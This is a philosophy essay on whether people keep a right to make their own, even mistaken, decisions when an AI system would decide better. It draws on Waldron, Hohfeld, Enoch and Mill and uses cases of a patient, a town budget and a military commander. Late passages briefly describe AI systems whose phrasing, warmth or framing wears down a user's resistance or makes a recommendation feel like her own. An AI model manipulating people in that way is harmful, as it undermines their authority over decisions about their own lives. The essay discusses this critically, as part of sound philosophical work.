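# Self-Determination and the Right to Err When AI Would Decide Better

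## What a right to err would protect

Self-determination is the standing of a person or political community to settle the decisions that make up its life by its own judgment. A right to err is the part of that standing that is tested when the judgment is poor. It is a claim to make a decision oneself, without anyone taking it over, even if another decider would do better. Philosophers worked on the idea well before there was any machine worth deferring to, in debates about whether people can have a moral right to do wrong, about personal autonomy, and about the right of peoples to govern themselves. AI changes who the other decider might be. It used to be another fallible person with interests of his own, but it may now be a system that decides better and has no self-interest.

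Suppose a woman with heart failure asks an AI system for a treatment plan. She has told the system that she wants to keep working and hates hospitals, and the plan takes this into account. It would give her a longer and easier life than any alternative. She reads and understands the plan, but turns it down and follows her own.

Now suppose a town is voting on two budget proposals. An AI system has shown the residents that one of them would lead to worse roads, worse schools and more debt, judged by goals the residents set themselves. The majority votes for that proposal anyway.

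Suppose a military commander picks the targets for a series of strikes. A machine would make fewer mistakes, so fewer civilians would die for the same military result. The commander knows this and still chooses the targets himself.

By stipulation, the AI decides better in all three cases, and for the patient and the town it decides better by the decider's own standards. Without that second stipulation there might be no error to discuss. If a patient cares less about long life than her doctors do, her refusal may be correct. The cases also differ in whom a mistake harms. The patient bears most or all of the harm from hers. The town's choice affects its residents, including those who voted against it and children who could not vote. The commander's mistakes kill people who had no part in his decision. If there is a right to err, the patient would presumably have a stronger claim to it than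 the commander.

### Claims and liberties

A right to do what one ought not to do sounds like a contradiction, and on one meaning of "a right" it is one. The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) showed that the word covers several distinct relations, which lawyers and everyone else habitually run together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its entry *Rights* (2005), defines the two that matter most here, with A and B for people and φ for any action:

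A has a *liberty* to φ exactly when A has no duty not to φ.

A has a *claim* that B φ exactly when B owes A a duty to φ.

A liberty (the entry's preferred term is Hohfeld's own, "privilege") concerns the duties of the person who holds it, whereas a claim, or claim-right, concerns somebody else's duties. The entry's example of a liberty is picking up a shell on the beach, which breaks no duty. This is a liberty without a claim, because another walker who reaches the shell first had no duty to leave it and so does no wrong either. It is also possible to have a claim without a liberty. A man who has promised his neighbour not to cut down the oak in his own garden has given up his liberty to fell it, but the neighbour still has a duty not to cut it down herself.

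Suppose the town's budget is wrong as well as wasteful, because it saves money by ending the care of a few disabled residents. If the town's "right" to adopt it is a liberty, then the town both has and does not have a duty not to adopt the budget, which is a contradiction. If the right is a claim, there is no contradiction. The town has a duty not to adopt the budget, and the national government has a duty to the town not to stop it. Both duties can hold at once because they require different things of different parties. The entry borrows an example from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in which antiwar protesters hold a rowdy demonstration near a Remembrance Day service. One can think both that the protesters ought to have stayed away and that the police ought to leave them alone.

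A right to do wrong is a claim that others not interfere with an act even though the act is morally wrong. Herstein, in *Defending the right to do wrong*, describes it as a right against the enforcement of one's own duty. The consistency of this idea shows only that such a right could exist. Showing that it does exist takes an argument of the kind Waldron gave in 1981. *Rights* also describes an easier way out of the paradox, on which the right is legal and the wrong is moral. For example, the law lets a shopper with a full cart push in ahead of a tired parent with triplets, although doing so is morally wrong. That reading is sound, but it doesn't settle the question for the patient or the town, which is whether anyone may morally take the decision from them, whatever the law allows.

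A claim requires someone to hold the matching duty, and an AI system is a poor candidate. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, argue that current systems are not moral agents and so cannot literally respect or disrespect anyone. Norms can still specify what such systems should be like, but the people who design and use them have the duty to meet those norms. The patient's claim is therefore against her hospital, her insurer and the engineers who built the software.

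On the same account, the duty to respect self-determination is stringent but *pro tanto*, meaning that weightier duties can outweigh it. A duty still counts when it is outweighed. In a standard example that *Rights* discusses, a starving man rightly eats a pie that someone else has left to cool on a window sill, but he still owes the owner an apology, and payment if he can manage it. By the same reasoning, if a hospital ever had good enough reason to take the decision away from the patient, it would owe her something for doing so.

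### What counts as an error

The patient's choice is imprudent, meaning that it is worse for her, but it is far from clear that she breaches any duty by making it. If she does not, she has a liberty to refuse as well as, perhaps, a claim that others let her, and there is no paradox for Hohfeld's distinction to remove. Her case raises the old question about paternalism. The budget that abandons the disabled residents is a moral wrong, and there the distinction is needed to explain how people could have a claim against interference with a choice they are not at liberty to make.

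The commander who thinks a bus is a troop carrier makes an honest mistake of fact. This is the oddest kind of error for a right to protect, because the person who makes it has no wish to defend it. A man about to drink bleach that he thinks is water can hardly complain if someone knocks the bottle out of his hand, since he wanted to drink water. The value of choosing for oneself gives little reason to let him drink it, because he never chose to drink bleach.

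The case is different once the person has heard the correction and does not accept it. Suppose the patient rejects the plan because she wrongly believes that one of its drugs will ruin her kidneys. Her doctor shows her the evidence, but she is not persuaded. Her belief is still false, but it is now her considered judgment on a question put to her directly. Telling her the facts respected that judgment, whereas treating her on the basis of the machine's assessment would override it.

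The cases also contain two levels of error that are easily confused. Each time the commander hits the wrong vehicle, he makes a mistake of fact. But he knows the machine's record and his own, so if his policy of choosing the targets himself is an error, it is a moral one. Likewise, the patient may be wrong about her kidneys, and she may separately be wrong to rely on her own opinion when a better one is available. A right to err applies to the decision to keep deciding for oneself. Particular mistakes result from that decision, and defending the right doesn't require claiming that they are worth making.

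### Force, replacement and pressure

Most obviously, a right to err would bar others from using force, for example by treating the patient against her will or sending in the police to shut the polling station. Writers on the right to do wrong usually have this kind of interference in mind, and the patient's claim against it is the easiest of her claims to accept.

Replacement can happen without force. A pharmacy could dispense only what the AI system had approved, without anyone touching the patient. A government could let the town vote as often as it liked and adopt the machine's budget regardless. The residents could still cast ballots, but they would lose what Hohfeld calls a *power*, an ability to change what people may or must do, as when a captain gives an order or a voter helps to elect a legislator. A right to err is therefore more than a claim to be left alone. The patient and the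 town want authorship, meaning that their own judgment should settle the matter.

Replacing someone as the decider also implies a judgment about her competence. Laitinen and Sahlgren hold that it is wrong to treat people as incapable of governing themselves when they have the capacity. On their account, a person needs only enough of this capacity to have the full right to govern herself. Children do not yet have enough and are entitled only to take part in decisions about their lives, while adults who have enough hold the full right, however capable they are beyond that. If Laitinen and Sahlgren are right, the patient needs only threshold competence, which is enough ability to decide. A machine that decides better lowers her comparative competence, which is her ability relative to another available decider, but she remains as able as she was before. Whether threshold competence should suffice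 when the stakes are high is open to dispute, most obviously in the commander's case.

Pressure and steering are harder to classify. The patient's hospital might enrol her in the AI's plan unless she fills in a form, or her insurer might charge her more for declining. The software might learn which phrasing wears down her resistance. In each case she formally still makes the final decision. Laitinen and Sahlgren treat this kind of manipulation as a violation of autonomy. They also describe a threat that requires no manipulator, which they call cognitive heteronomy. People who defer to algorithms often enough may end up making choices that are theirs only in name, and may lose some of their ability to choose for themselves.

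A right to err cannot exclude advice, or it would be a right to stay ignorant. Advice from AI systems does change people's decisions. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) reports a small experiment in which nine primary care physicians followed 50.5 percent of what clinical guidelines called for when they worked alone and 70.0 percent after they read an AI system's recommendations. The doctors often adopted only some of the recommendations, and few of their changes were for the worse. Nobody forced or replaced them, and nothing suggests that anyone steered them. A right to err would permit this kind of openly stated evidence and rule out deception. It is much less certain whether the right would permit defaults and surcharges, and its defenders have to say how far it restricts them.

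### Reasons for human control that need no right to err

Much of the case for keeping humans in charge of machines has nothing to do with a right to err. One common argument is that somebody must answer for the result. If AI systems cannot bear duties, a strike that no human chose may leave no one to blame for the deaths. This is a serious concern, but it is a reason to place a duty on the commander for the sake of the people his strikes may kill, and he cannot release himself from that duty. He would hold a right to err for his own sake or his community's, and people can ordinarily waive such a right. Answerability also does not always require the answerable person to make the decision, since an officer can answer for having deployed the machine. The argument barely applies to the patient, who is the main person to whom anyone would have to answer. A person about whom others decide may claim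 that a human should make the decision, but that is not a right to err, because the claim does not belong to the decider.

The other argument is that the AI may not be better, or may be better on average but worse in the case at hand. Such doubt is often an excellent reason for people to keep a decision for themselves, but only until the evidence resolves it. We assume a superior AI to set this reason aside and see whether any others remain.

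How well the stipulation that AI would decide better fits the facts of 2026 depends on the task. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI agent with four board-certified physicians on 311 simulated emergency cases built from real hospital records. The agent diagnosed 87.8 percent correctly and the physicians 78.1 percent. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's system AMIE with 21 primary care doctors, using actors as patients. Specialists rated AMIE's treatments appropriate in 87 percent of first visits, against 66 percent for the doctors. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested AMIE in a real clinic, where its plans were similar in overall quality to the doctors' but less practical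 and cost-effective. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes a model that gave good advice overall but weaker advice in complex cases, though unaided physicians chose an optimal treatment in only 47.1 percent of their decisions on such cases.

For the town, the relevant skill is prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing contest between AI systems and people with exceptional forecasting records, judged in July 2026 that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, although it had to extrapolate from human forecasts made in 2024. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a separate tournament in which ten professionals finished ahead of a team of the ten best bots, but by a margin that could easily be due to chance. A budget vote, however, depends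 on conditional questions about what will happen if the town spends its money one way and not another. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the specialists he consulted think AI still trails the best human forecasters on those questions. They would not guess whether it beats an ordinary intelligent person, the comparison that matters for a town of ordinary voters. None of this work tested the choice of military targets.

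## The moral right to do wrong

Most of the modern debate about whether anyone has a moral right to do wrong starts from Jeremy Waldron's 1981 paper "A Right to Do Wrong", but the idea is older. Mautner (1993) finds it clearly stated in the work of Francis Hutcheson, who became a professor at Glasgow in 1730. The English political philosopher William Godwin rejected it in the 1790s. He held that people must always do whatever brings the greatest benefit to everyone, and wrote that nothing could be more absurd than a right to do wrong.

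Waldron's cases are mostly minor. A lottery winner gives nothing to charity, a man on a train rudely rebuffs a stranger, a campaign worker manipulates simple-minded voters, and an athlete competes in a racially segregated event. An onlooker may well think that each is acting wrongly and also that nobody has the right to stop him.

These two thoughts fit together because a right, as Waldron understands it, gives its holder no reason to do anything. Waldron imagines asking a man why he spent all his money on racehorses and champagne, in a passage that Kubota (久保田) translates into Japanese in *不正を働く権利*. If the man replies that he was exercising his moral right, he has in effect declined to answer. Muñoz, in *The Right to Do Wrong*, makes the same point about a flu shot. A woman who refuses one may be within her rights, but the fact that it is her body does not show that refusing is wise, or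 even decent. So the lottery winner may have no defence of what he does with his money, but he still has grounds for complaint against anyone who takes it from him to give to the poor.

### Waldron's argument

The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A moral right covers a whole class of acts, and the reason for having the right is that choice within that class matters.
2. Choice matters most in the parts of life where people settle what kind of person to be.
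3. A right that left out every wrong act would cover only acts that morality requires and acts to which morality is indifferent, and choice among those does not matter in this way.
4. So a right that does its job must cover some wrong acts.

Wright (2009), in *Subjectivity and Fallibility in the Instrumental and Epistemic Defenses*, explains what the first premise involves. Whether a woman has a right to join a racist party depends on whether joining a party is the kind of decision that belongs to her, not on whether joining this one does her any good. She has the same right whether she meets frightened children on a march and feels ashamed or goes home with all her prejudices confirmed. Waldron's argument for the freedom to do wrong therefore doesn't depend on people learning from it.

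He also does not think there is a separate right to do wrong, alongside free speech and the rest. Wright explains that there could hardly be one, because violating other people's rights is wrong, so a right to do wrong acts as such would cover violations of rights, including violations of this very right. "The right to do wrong" is better understood as a consequence of having ordinary rights, each of which covers some acts that its holder ought not to perform.

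Waldron supports the second premise by appealing to a liberal consensus that formed over centuries. His list, which Laitinen's *Oikeus toimia väärin?* (2012) gives in Finnish, includes political activity, intimate relationships, the public expression of opinion, joining associations, taking part in self-governing groups such as trade unions and political organisations, and choosing an occupation. Medical treatment is not on the list, but the reasoning behind the list seems to extend easily to deciding how to spend what may be one's last years.

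The argument depends mostly on its third premise. Suppose we removed wrong acts from what a right protects. When morality calls for one of the options, such as respectful behaviour at a funeral, Waldron argues that the alternatives are wrong simply because they are not what morality calls for. Removing them would leave the mourner free to do only what he must do anyway, so he would have no choice. When morality calls for none of the options, the choice concerns only what Waldron describes as "the banalities and trivia of human life", such as Muñoz's example of choosing between chocolate and vanilla ice cream. A right limited to doing one's duty and making trivial choices would be worth little.

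### Whether permissible choices would be enough

The third premise is also the weakest. Waldron counts an act as required if morality calls for it, and as prohibited if it is open to moral criticism. Wright objects that this leaves out the many acts that people have some moral reason to do but no duty to do. If giving to charity is one of them, the lottery winner faces a serious moral choice in which neither option is wrong, even if one is better. Waldron's argument works only if people must do whatever they have moral reason to do but need not always avoid what they have moral reason to avoid, and he gives no reason to accept this asymmetry.

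Morally indifferent choices need not be trivial either. Wright's example is someone who becomes a philosopher instead of entering the family business. Neither career is morally better, but the decision shapes most of a life. *Revisiting the Right to Do Wrong* (Bolinger 2017) combines the two objections. People can develop their moral character by choosing among permissible acts, if some are morally better than others. They can also shape who they are by choosing among morally indifferent options, if the options differ enough in other ways. Neither requires a right to do wrong. As Laitinen observes, the critics generally agree with Waldron that the areas on his list matter, but they deny that people need wrong options to define themselves in those areas.

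The premise is therefore false as a universal claim, but it is more plausible in politics. A voter whose ballot counted only when she chose an acceptable candidate would not be taking part in an election, however many acceptable candidates there were, because someone else would already have decided what the election was meant to decide. Free speech is similar. Laitinen notes that the freedom to choose can be part of what makes a practice such as democracy valuable, and that Waldron gives an example of this kind. This argument is narrower than the one about self-definition and probably stronger, but it does not cover the case of the man in the railway carriage.

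### Why not judge each case separately?

William Galston rejected Waldron's thesis in a 1983 reply. Laitinen takes Galston's objection to be, roughly, that rights and right action are different things but too closely connected for anyone to have a right to do wrong. He compares them to the sides of a square. Height and width are different dimensions and can differ in a rectangle, but in a square they are always equal. If whatever gives people moral rights also makes acts right, a right to do wrong would be like a square with unequal sides.

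Waldron answered Galston the same year, and Waldron's 1981 paper already contains the basis for an answer. The reasons an act is wrong can differ from the reasons a person has a right to choose it. The lottery winner's stinginess is wrong because there are people he could easily help. He has a right to his choice because it matters that people run their own lives, and this does not obviously matter less when someone runs his life badly. To show that rights and right action are connected like the sides of a square, Galston would need to show that these reasons always coincide, and here they don't seem to.

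The worry is more troublesome if rights exist to promote autonomy, meaning people's capacity to direct their own lives. We could then ask in each case whether the particular act promotes autonomy, and the woman who joins the racist party and stops listening to anyone outside it is probably becoming less able to direct her own life. Wright thinks Waldron has no explicit answer to this, and offers one on his behalf that resembles a familiar defence of moral rules. People who interfere "for her own good" are fallible, and they are often just offended by what she is doing. If everyone could inspect everyone else's choices and step in whenever autonomy seemed to require it, people would have less autonomy overall than under general rights that protect such choices from interference, even though those rights leave some wrong acts unhindered.

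A machine that decides better weakens this defence. Wright allows that an omniscient and benevolent God might know exactly when to interfere. No AI system meets that standard, but every improvement in the interferer's judgment removes part of the reason for a blanket rule. Bolinger traces people's belief in a right to do wrong to a principle of caution, based on a difference between the risk of wrongly interfering and the risk of wrongly holding back. If caution were the only basis for the right, the right would also weaken as the risk of error fell.

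The argument from fallibility would weaken more slowly than one might expect, however. On Wright's account, the interferer has to know how being overruled will affect a person's ability to direct her life. That requires working out what would be best for her and then predicting how she will react to the interference. An AI system could be excellent at choosing treatments but bad at predicting what compulsory treatment does to people. If we stipulate that it is good at both, the argument no longer gives a reason against interfering.

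Wright has a second defence that does not depend on the interferer's limitations. It starts from the liberal principle that a restriction on someone's freedom must be justifiable to that person. If we restrict a harmless act because it is wrong, we can justify this to the person only if she knows it is wrong. A machine's certainty does not give her that knowledge. Oddly, the defence therefore protects only people who don't realise they are doing wrong. It also covers only harmless acts, so it does not protect a bomber who sincerely believes he is doing right.

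### What the right is against

It is still unclear what a right to do wrong requires others not to do. In *Rights to Do Wrong*, a set of Pomona College class notes on Waldron's paper, a student objects that Waldron has shown at most a right against certain kinds of interference. A man who says racist things has a right that nobody bludgeon him, but that is just the right not to be bludgeoned. Others may still talk over him, so it is hard to see that he has a right to say racist things.

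*A Legal Right to Do Legal Wrong* (Herstein 2015) offers a test that answers much of this objection. A right counts as a right to do wrong only if it rules out means of enforcement that would normally be acceptable against wrongdoing of that kind. In the United States, the police may not use deadly force on a fleeing suspect who is not dangerous, even if they have no other way to stop him. That does not give him a right to escape, because the objection is only to the shooting. Diplomatic immunity, by contrast, meets this test. A diplomat has the same legal duties as everyone else, but the host country may not prosecute him for breaching them, even though prosecution is an ordinary response to crime. Herstein wrote the test for law, but it works equally well for morality.

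If the lottery winner owed money to a builder, a court could order him to pay and take the sum from his account if he refused. Nobody thinks this is an outrageous way to enforce a duty. If he also has a duty to give to charity, but no court may take the money to make him do so, then he has a right against the enforcement of that specific duty, which is more than the right not to be bludgeoned. On Herstein's account, a right to do wrong can block some forms of enforcement and leave others open, so the winner's friends may still call him a miser. Mark Osiel, whose book Muñoz reviews, argues that such informal stigma helps a society grant generous legal rights without inviting everyone to abuse them.

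Herstein adds a condition that is harder for Waldron to meet. A right includes a right to do wrong only if leaving the wrong option open is part of its purpose. Anyone may buy fertiliser from a garden shop, and this freedom may happen to help a bomb-maker, but it gives him no right to make bombs, because helping bomb-makers is not its purpose. By the same reasoning, if rights protect wrong acts only as a side effect of being general, they are not rights to do those wrongs. It is plausible that voting meets the condition, since the purpose of a vote is to let someone choose among candidates, including bad ones, but it is less clear that rudeness does.

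Herstein's earlier paper, *Defending the right to do wrong*, claims that some wrongdoing does meet the condition. He argues that an autonomous life requires some protected choice to do wrong, because people must be able to form their own moral character. He concedes that the critics may have shown that such rights are rarer or weaker than Waldron supposed, but maintains that they exist at least sometimes. This modest conclusion leaves open which wrongs the right covers, and the two most useful answers to that question differ.

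### Which wrongs it could cover

The political philosopher Christopher Wellman accepts that individuals have a claim against interference when they are ungenerous or discourteous, like the lottery winner who keeps his money or the man in the carriage who is rude. But he denies that this claim ever extends to acts that violate someone else's rights. Suppose a man is about to shoot an innocent person. A bystander who knocks the gun out of his hand does him no wrong, however much the decision to shoot means to him or expresses the person he has chosen to be. The victim's claim not to be shot would be worth little if the gunman had a claim not to be stopped. Wellman uses this point mainly against those who argue that because individuals have a right to do wrong, states have a right to commit injustices.

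Wellman's limit protects only some of Waldron's own examples. If voters have a right not to be manipulated, the campaign worker loses his protection. Applying the limit also requires attention to who is interfering. Kubota describes a case from legal theory in which a factory discharges waste into a lake and ruins the local fishermen's living. The fishermen obtain a court order against the discharge but, still unsatisfied, block the factory's outlet by force. The court then makes them pay damages for interfering with the business. The owner seems to have a duty not to discharge the waste and also a claim that the fishermen not stop him, although he is violating their rights. The case is better understood as a rule about who may enforce the duty than as a counterexample to Wellman, because the court could have closed the outlet itself, whereas nobody may force the lottery winner to be generous.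 Similarly, a company whose AI system had correctly identified a violation of rights might still have no standing to stop it, even where a court would.

Whether Wellman's limit leaves any right to do wrong depends on whether acts such as stinginess and rudeness breach a duty. If they are bad but not forbidden, the lottery winner is at liberty to keep his money. His claim is then only a claim to do something he may do anyway, and the paradox that made Waldron's thesis interesting disappears. Alternatively, he may breach a duty that gives nobody in particular a claim on his money. Waldron allows for such duties. In Hohfeld's scheme every duty corresponds to somebody's claim, which suits contract and property law, but Waldron thinks an act can be morally wrong for reasons unrelated to anyone's rights. If Waldron is correct, the lottery winner has a right to do wrong, and Wellman's limit does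 not affect it.

The moral right to do wrong seems to me real but small. Anyone who thinks that every duty is owed to someone who can demand its performance will conclude that the right covers nothing. Rudeness is a hard case even for those who reject that view. The stranger in the carriage is the one entitled to resent the man's rebuff, which suggests that he has wronged her in particular. Wellman has to hold that the man can wrong her without violating her rights.

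Callaghan (2022), in *A Revision on Waldron's Autonomy Defense of Moral Rights*, replaces Waldron's division of acts into required, prohibited and indifferent with a test of whether reasonable people can disagree about an act's morality. On his view, the right covers only acts about which they can. People do not normally need a right against interference with acts that are unquestionably permissible, and they cannot have a right to do what is unquestionably impermissible. A protected act may still be wrong, so people can have a right to do wrong, but only where the wrongness is open to reasonable dispute.

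Neither Callaghan's view nor Wellman's gives the gunman a right against interference. The two views differ on cases such as late-term abortion. Herstein mentions that some people consider it wrong but also think that women have a moral right to choose it. On Wellman's view we must first settle whether the foetus has rights that abortion would violate, while on Callaghan's it is enough for the right that reasonable people disagree about the act. Wellman's view would protect a gratuitously cruel remark to a stranger, but Callaghan's would give the speaker no right against interference if nobody could reasonably defend the remark. There may still be other good reasons not to fine people for being nasty.

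Callaghan's test also makes the right depend on the state of moral argument, which a very capable AI system might change. Suppose the system made a case against a disputed act that no competent and honest person could resist. The act would become unquestionably impermissible, and the right to do it would lapse. Whether the system's verdict alone could have the same effect depends on what makes a disagreement reasonable. If a view is reasonable only when it fits the best available evidence, and the system's record counts as evidence, the right will cover fewer acts as AI improves. But if a view is reasonable when a competent person can hold it in good faith after hearing the other side, people can still reasonably disagree with a system that is right.

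### From wrongs to mistakes

Most of the choices that an AI system would make better than a person would involve no wrongdoing. Laitinen remarks that a person has a moral right to smash his own stereo, although having the right gives him no reason to do it. He does not find a right to act stupidly puzzling in the way that a right to act wrongly is.

Someone can therefore reject the right to do wrong altogether and still accept a right to err. Godwin came close to this position. He denied that anyone has a right to act against the general good, but, as Kubota explains, he also gave each person a "sphere of discretion" within which others may not impose their opinions. If a man misjudges what would do the most good, those who notice ought to try to persuade him, but they may not simply command him, even when they are right. As Kubota points out, this is hard to reconcile with the rest of Godwin's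 theory, because it is odd to respect a man's mistaken judgment if only the general good counts. Still, one can consistently deny a right to do wrong and accept a sphere of discretion, and this combination is almost exactly what the patient with heart failure would want from her hospital. The doctors and their software may argue with her for as long as she is willing to listen, but she makes the decision.

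The patient has turned down the better plan because she wrongly believes that one of its drugs will ruin her kidneys. She seems to have no duty to accept it. Wellman's limit does not apply to her, because her refusal violates nobody's rights. Bolinger's objection to Waldron doesn't apply either, since Bolinger denies that people need wrong options and this option is not wrong. On Callaghan's scheme her refusal looks unquestionably permissible, and such acts do not *normally* need a right against interference because few people bother to interfere with them. A superior machine makes her case less normal, because a hospital that knows it has a better plan has a benevolent motive to interfere. She may need a claim against interference because someone wants to prevent an act that harms nobody else.

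Suppose now that she has a six-year-old son, and that her mistake also wrongs him by shortening her life for no good reason. If it violates his rights too, as it may, Wellman's limit removes any claim she had against the enforcement of her duty to him. It still does not follow that the hospital may hold her down and inject her, because she has a separate right over her body, just as the racist speaker has a right not to be bludgeoned. Under Herstein's test, that is different from a right to fail her son. Her right over her body protects her from the injection, but she may need a right to err to stop her insurer from raising her premium.

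Waldron's first two premises apply to her case without much trouble. How to live with a failing heart is the sort of decision by which people settle what their lives will be like, and a right to make it would have to cover a range of options. The third premise works better here than in Waldron's original argument. Removing the wrong options usually leaves a person many permissible ones, which is why Wright and Bolinger can say that enough remains. But if we remove every option that is worse than the best, there is usually only one left, so a patient who may choose only the treatment the machine ranks first has no choice to make.

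This reply has its own limit, because the hospital could offer her the ten best plans and rule out only the disastrous ones. She would then have real alternatives, and a critic could say about bad options what Bolinger says about wrong ones, that people can shape their lives perfectly well without them. Waldron's argument cannot show that she needs the disastrous options too. Anyone who thinks she may refuse all ten plans must explain why it is valuable for her to decide for herself, even when she decides badly.

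A right to err covers knowingly selfish choices only if it includes a right to do wrong. Suppose a lottery winner asks an AI system what he should do with his winnings. It shows him that a tenth of the money, which he would hardly miss, would pay for operations to restore the sight of several hundred people. He checks the figures and agrees that he ought to give the money, but buys a boat with it instead. The AI would have decided better by his own standards as well as everyone else's.

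Waldron would protect the man, and so would Wellman, provided that none of the blind people has a right to the money. Callaghan's test probably protects him too, because reasonable people disagree about how much the rich must give, although he himself thinks he is acting wrongly. Wright's second defence does not protect him, because we can easily justify interference to someone who already accepts the reason for it. These writers therefore disagree about him, but none of their arguments counts against the patient.

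The man with the boat also shows that an AI's better judgment is sometimes irrelevant. The patient disputes what the AI system has found, so its reliability bears on whether others should act on its findings against her wishes. The man disputes nothing, so he has made no mistake for better judgment to correct. Anyone who took his money would be enforcing a duty he admits to having, and that person's superior knowledge, or their software's, cannot be what entitles them to do so.

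## Why deciding for oneself may matter more than deciding well

The most common argument for a right to err starts from the value of running one's own life. It has three premises.

1. Being the author of one's life is good for a person in itself, apart from any good results it brings.
2. A person is the author of a decision only if her choice takes effect, even when it is worse than the one another decider would have made.
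3. This good is weighty enough to give others a duty not to take over the decisions that make up her life.

If all three are true, the patient with heart failure has a claim to decide on her own treatment even though the machine's judgment is better. Unlike Waldron's argument, this one does not depend on whether she would still have enough good options if someone removed the bad ones.

The philosopher David Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, supports the first premise by describing people who lack authorship of their lives. One stumbles into a career and never comes to endorse it, another is forced into her relationships, and a cult member follows his leader's detailed rules without questioning them. These lives may have a lot of good in them, but Enoch thinks they lack something important. He borrows from Joseph Raz the idea that an autonomous person is *part*-author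 of her life, since circumstances always shape much of it. So the premise does not require people to decide everything, or to decide without help.

These examples don't clearly separate the value of deciding for oneself from the value of good results, because people who drift or are forced into careers and marriages also tend to end up with worse ones. *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy* (Enoch 2023) and a companion draft on thinking for oneself give a better example. Suppose a man's mother would choose a better romantic partner for him than he would. It still makes sense for him to choose for himself and accept a somewhat worse match, which suggests that he values making the choice apart from its results.

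Enoch suspects in the draft that autonomy, like spontaneity, is often a by-product of aiming at something else. It would be odd for a patient to turn down a treatment in order to be autonomous. The patient with heart failure is instead trying to protect her kidneys. But her authorship can give other people a reason to leave the decision to her, even if it is not one of her reasons for deciding as she does.

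### Having the say and living by one's commitments

The word "autonomy" covers two goods that usually come together, which Enoch calls *sovereignty* and *non-alienation*. A person has sovereignty over a matter if she has the last word on it, and non-alienation to the extent that her own deep commitments determine how it goes. Enoch imagines that he is committed to a diet but is about to give in to a fancy dessert when his son takes it away. The son has brought his father's life closer to his father's commitments, but he has also taken the decision from him. Enoch thinks paternalism always offends against sovereignty, at least at first sight, even when it helps a weak-willed person live as he wants to.

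An AI system with enough information could do what the son does across a whole life. Suppose it has read the patient's letters and medical records and talked with her for years. It knows that she cares far more about her work than about avoiding side effects, and her hospital gives her whatever treatment it selects. She would live by her commitments more faithfully than if she had chosen for herself, but she would have no say. Taken alone, non-alienation would therefore be a reason to put the system in charge. It cannot support a right to err against such a system, so that right has to rest on sovereignty.

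Medical researchers already discuss a modest version of this system, which predicts what an unconscious patient would have chosen. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* reports the objection that such predictions reconstruct a patient's likely preferences but do not express her will. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, points out that the strength of this objection depends on what one means by autonomy. A doctor who understands autonomy as sovereignty will find both the predictor and asking the family futile, while one who understands it as consistency with the patient's preferences may find an accurate predictor helpful. An unconscious patient cannot make the final decision anyway, so the predictor does not take it from her. The woman with heart failure is awake and refusing, and greater accuracy would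 not help the hospital's case. As Enoch argues, if a decision is mine and I have made it, what I would have decided under other conditions is irrelevant.

Some philosophers think sovereignty has little or no value. Enoch mentions Mikhail Valdman, who in 2010 denied that something very like it has any value. Enoch replies by challenging anyone who shares this view to watch a scene from the comedy *Curb Your Enthusiasm* and insist that the hostess's autonomy is in no way compromised. This reply appeals to intuition, so it will not persuade someone who lacks that intuition.

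*Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* summarises a less extreme view, held by Daniel Brudney and John Lantos. They distinguish agency, the capacity to choose for reasons, from authenticity, which is building a life on one's own values. If a patient refuses life-sustaining treatment for reasons at odds with the values she has lived by, they doubt that exercising choice is in itself worth more than her life. They think doctors should respect a refusal of such treatment only if it is also authentic.

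This position becomes less attractive once one asks who judges authenticity. If an AI system knows the patient's values best, her refusal will count only when the system judges it authentic, and she no longer makes the final decision. Brudney and Lantos could accept that result. Anyone who finds it disturbing already values sovereignty to some degree for its own sake.

Enoch thinks the weight of the two goods varies with the subject. He gives no general ranking and leaves open whether one is more basic. In sex, he thinks sovereignty matters far more. If someone says no, it is irrelevant that she would have consented under better conditions, even if her refusal comes from a desire she wishes she did not have. He is also especially confident that sovereignty matters in politics, because political liberty is partly about who gets to decide for whom, and a government that ruled in harmony with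 everyone's deep commitments could still be a dictatorship.

Medical cases are more mixed. Enoch compares two conscious patients who refuse a blood transfusion. One is afraid of needles and wishes he were not, while the other is a Christian Scientist whose faith forbids transfusions. Transfusing either against their will violates their sovereignty, but it is worse in the Christian Scientist's case because it also goes against commitments central to who she is. The patient with heart failure is more like the man who fears needles. Her refusal rests on a mistake about a drug, and the plan she refuses suits her commitments well. She still has a claim to decide for herself, but it is weaker than the Christian Scientist's.

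Enoch's distinction also applies to defaults, such as enrolling the patient in the AI's plan unless she fills in a form. His example is a diner who keeps kosher but has a weakness for bacon. If the cafeteria owner deliberately places the bacon below eye level, the diner can still take it, and he is more likely to live by his commitments. Enoch thinks something is still lost, since full autonomy requires living by one's commitments *because* one had the say, and here the owner's arrangement explains much of the result. Telling the diner which dish contains bacon does not have this effect, because it informs his reasoning rather than bypassing it. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI systems whose warmth, framing and gentle repetition can make a recommendation feel like the user's own, so that her agreement is poor evidence that the decision was hers.

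On this view a default is never ideal, but it is not always wrong. Enoch thinks whether it is wrong depends on what the people involved owe each other, and a hospital plausibly owes its patients more than a cafeteria owes its customers. The insurer's surcharge is different because it charges the patient for refusing. If it were high enough, the patient would still have the right to refuse but could not afford to use it.

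### Mill's two arguments

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gives two arguments for leaving people to run their own lives, and AI affects them very differently. One is that even the most ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, so when the public interferes in purely personal conduct, it will probably interfere wrongly and in the wrong place. Mill calls this the strongest argument against such interference. It would fail if an AI system understood a patient's body and aims better than she did.

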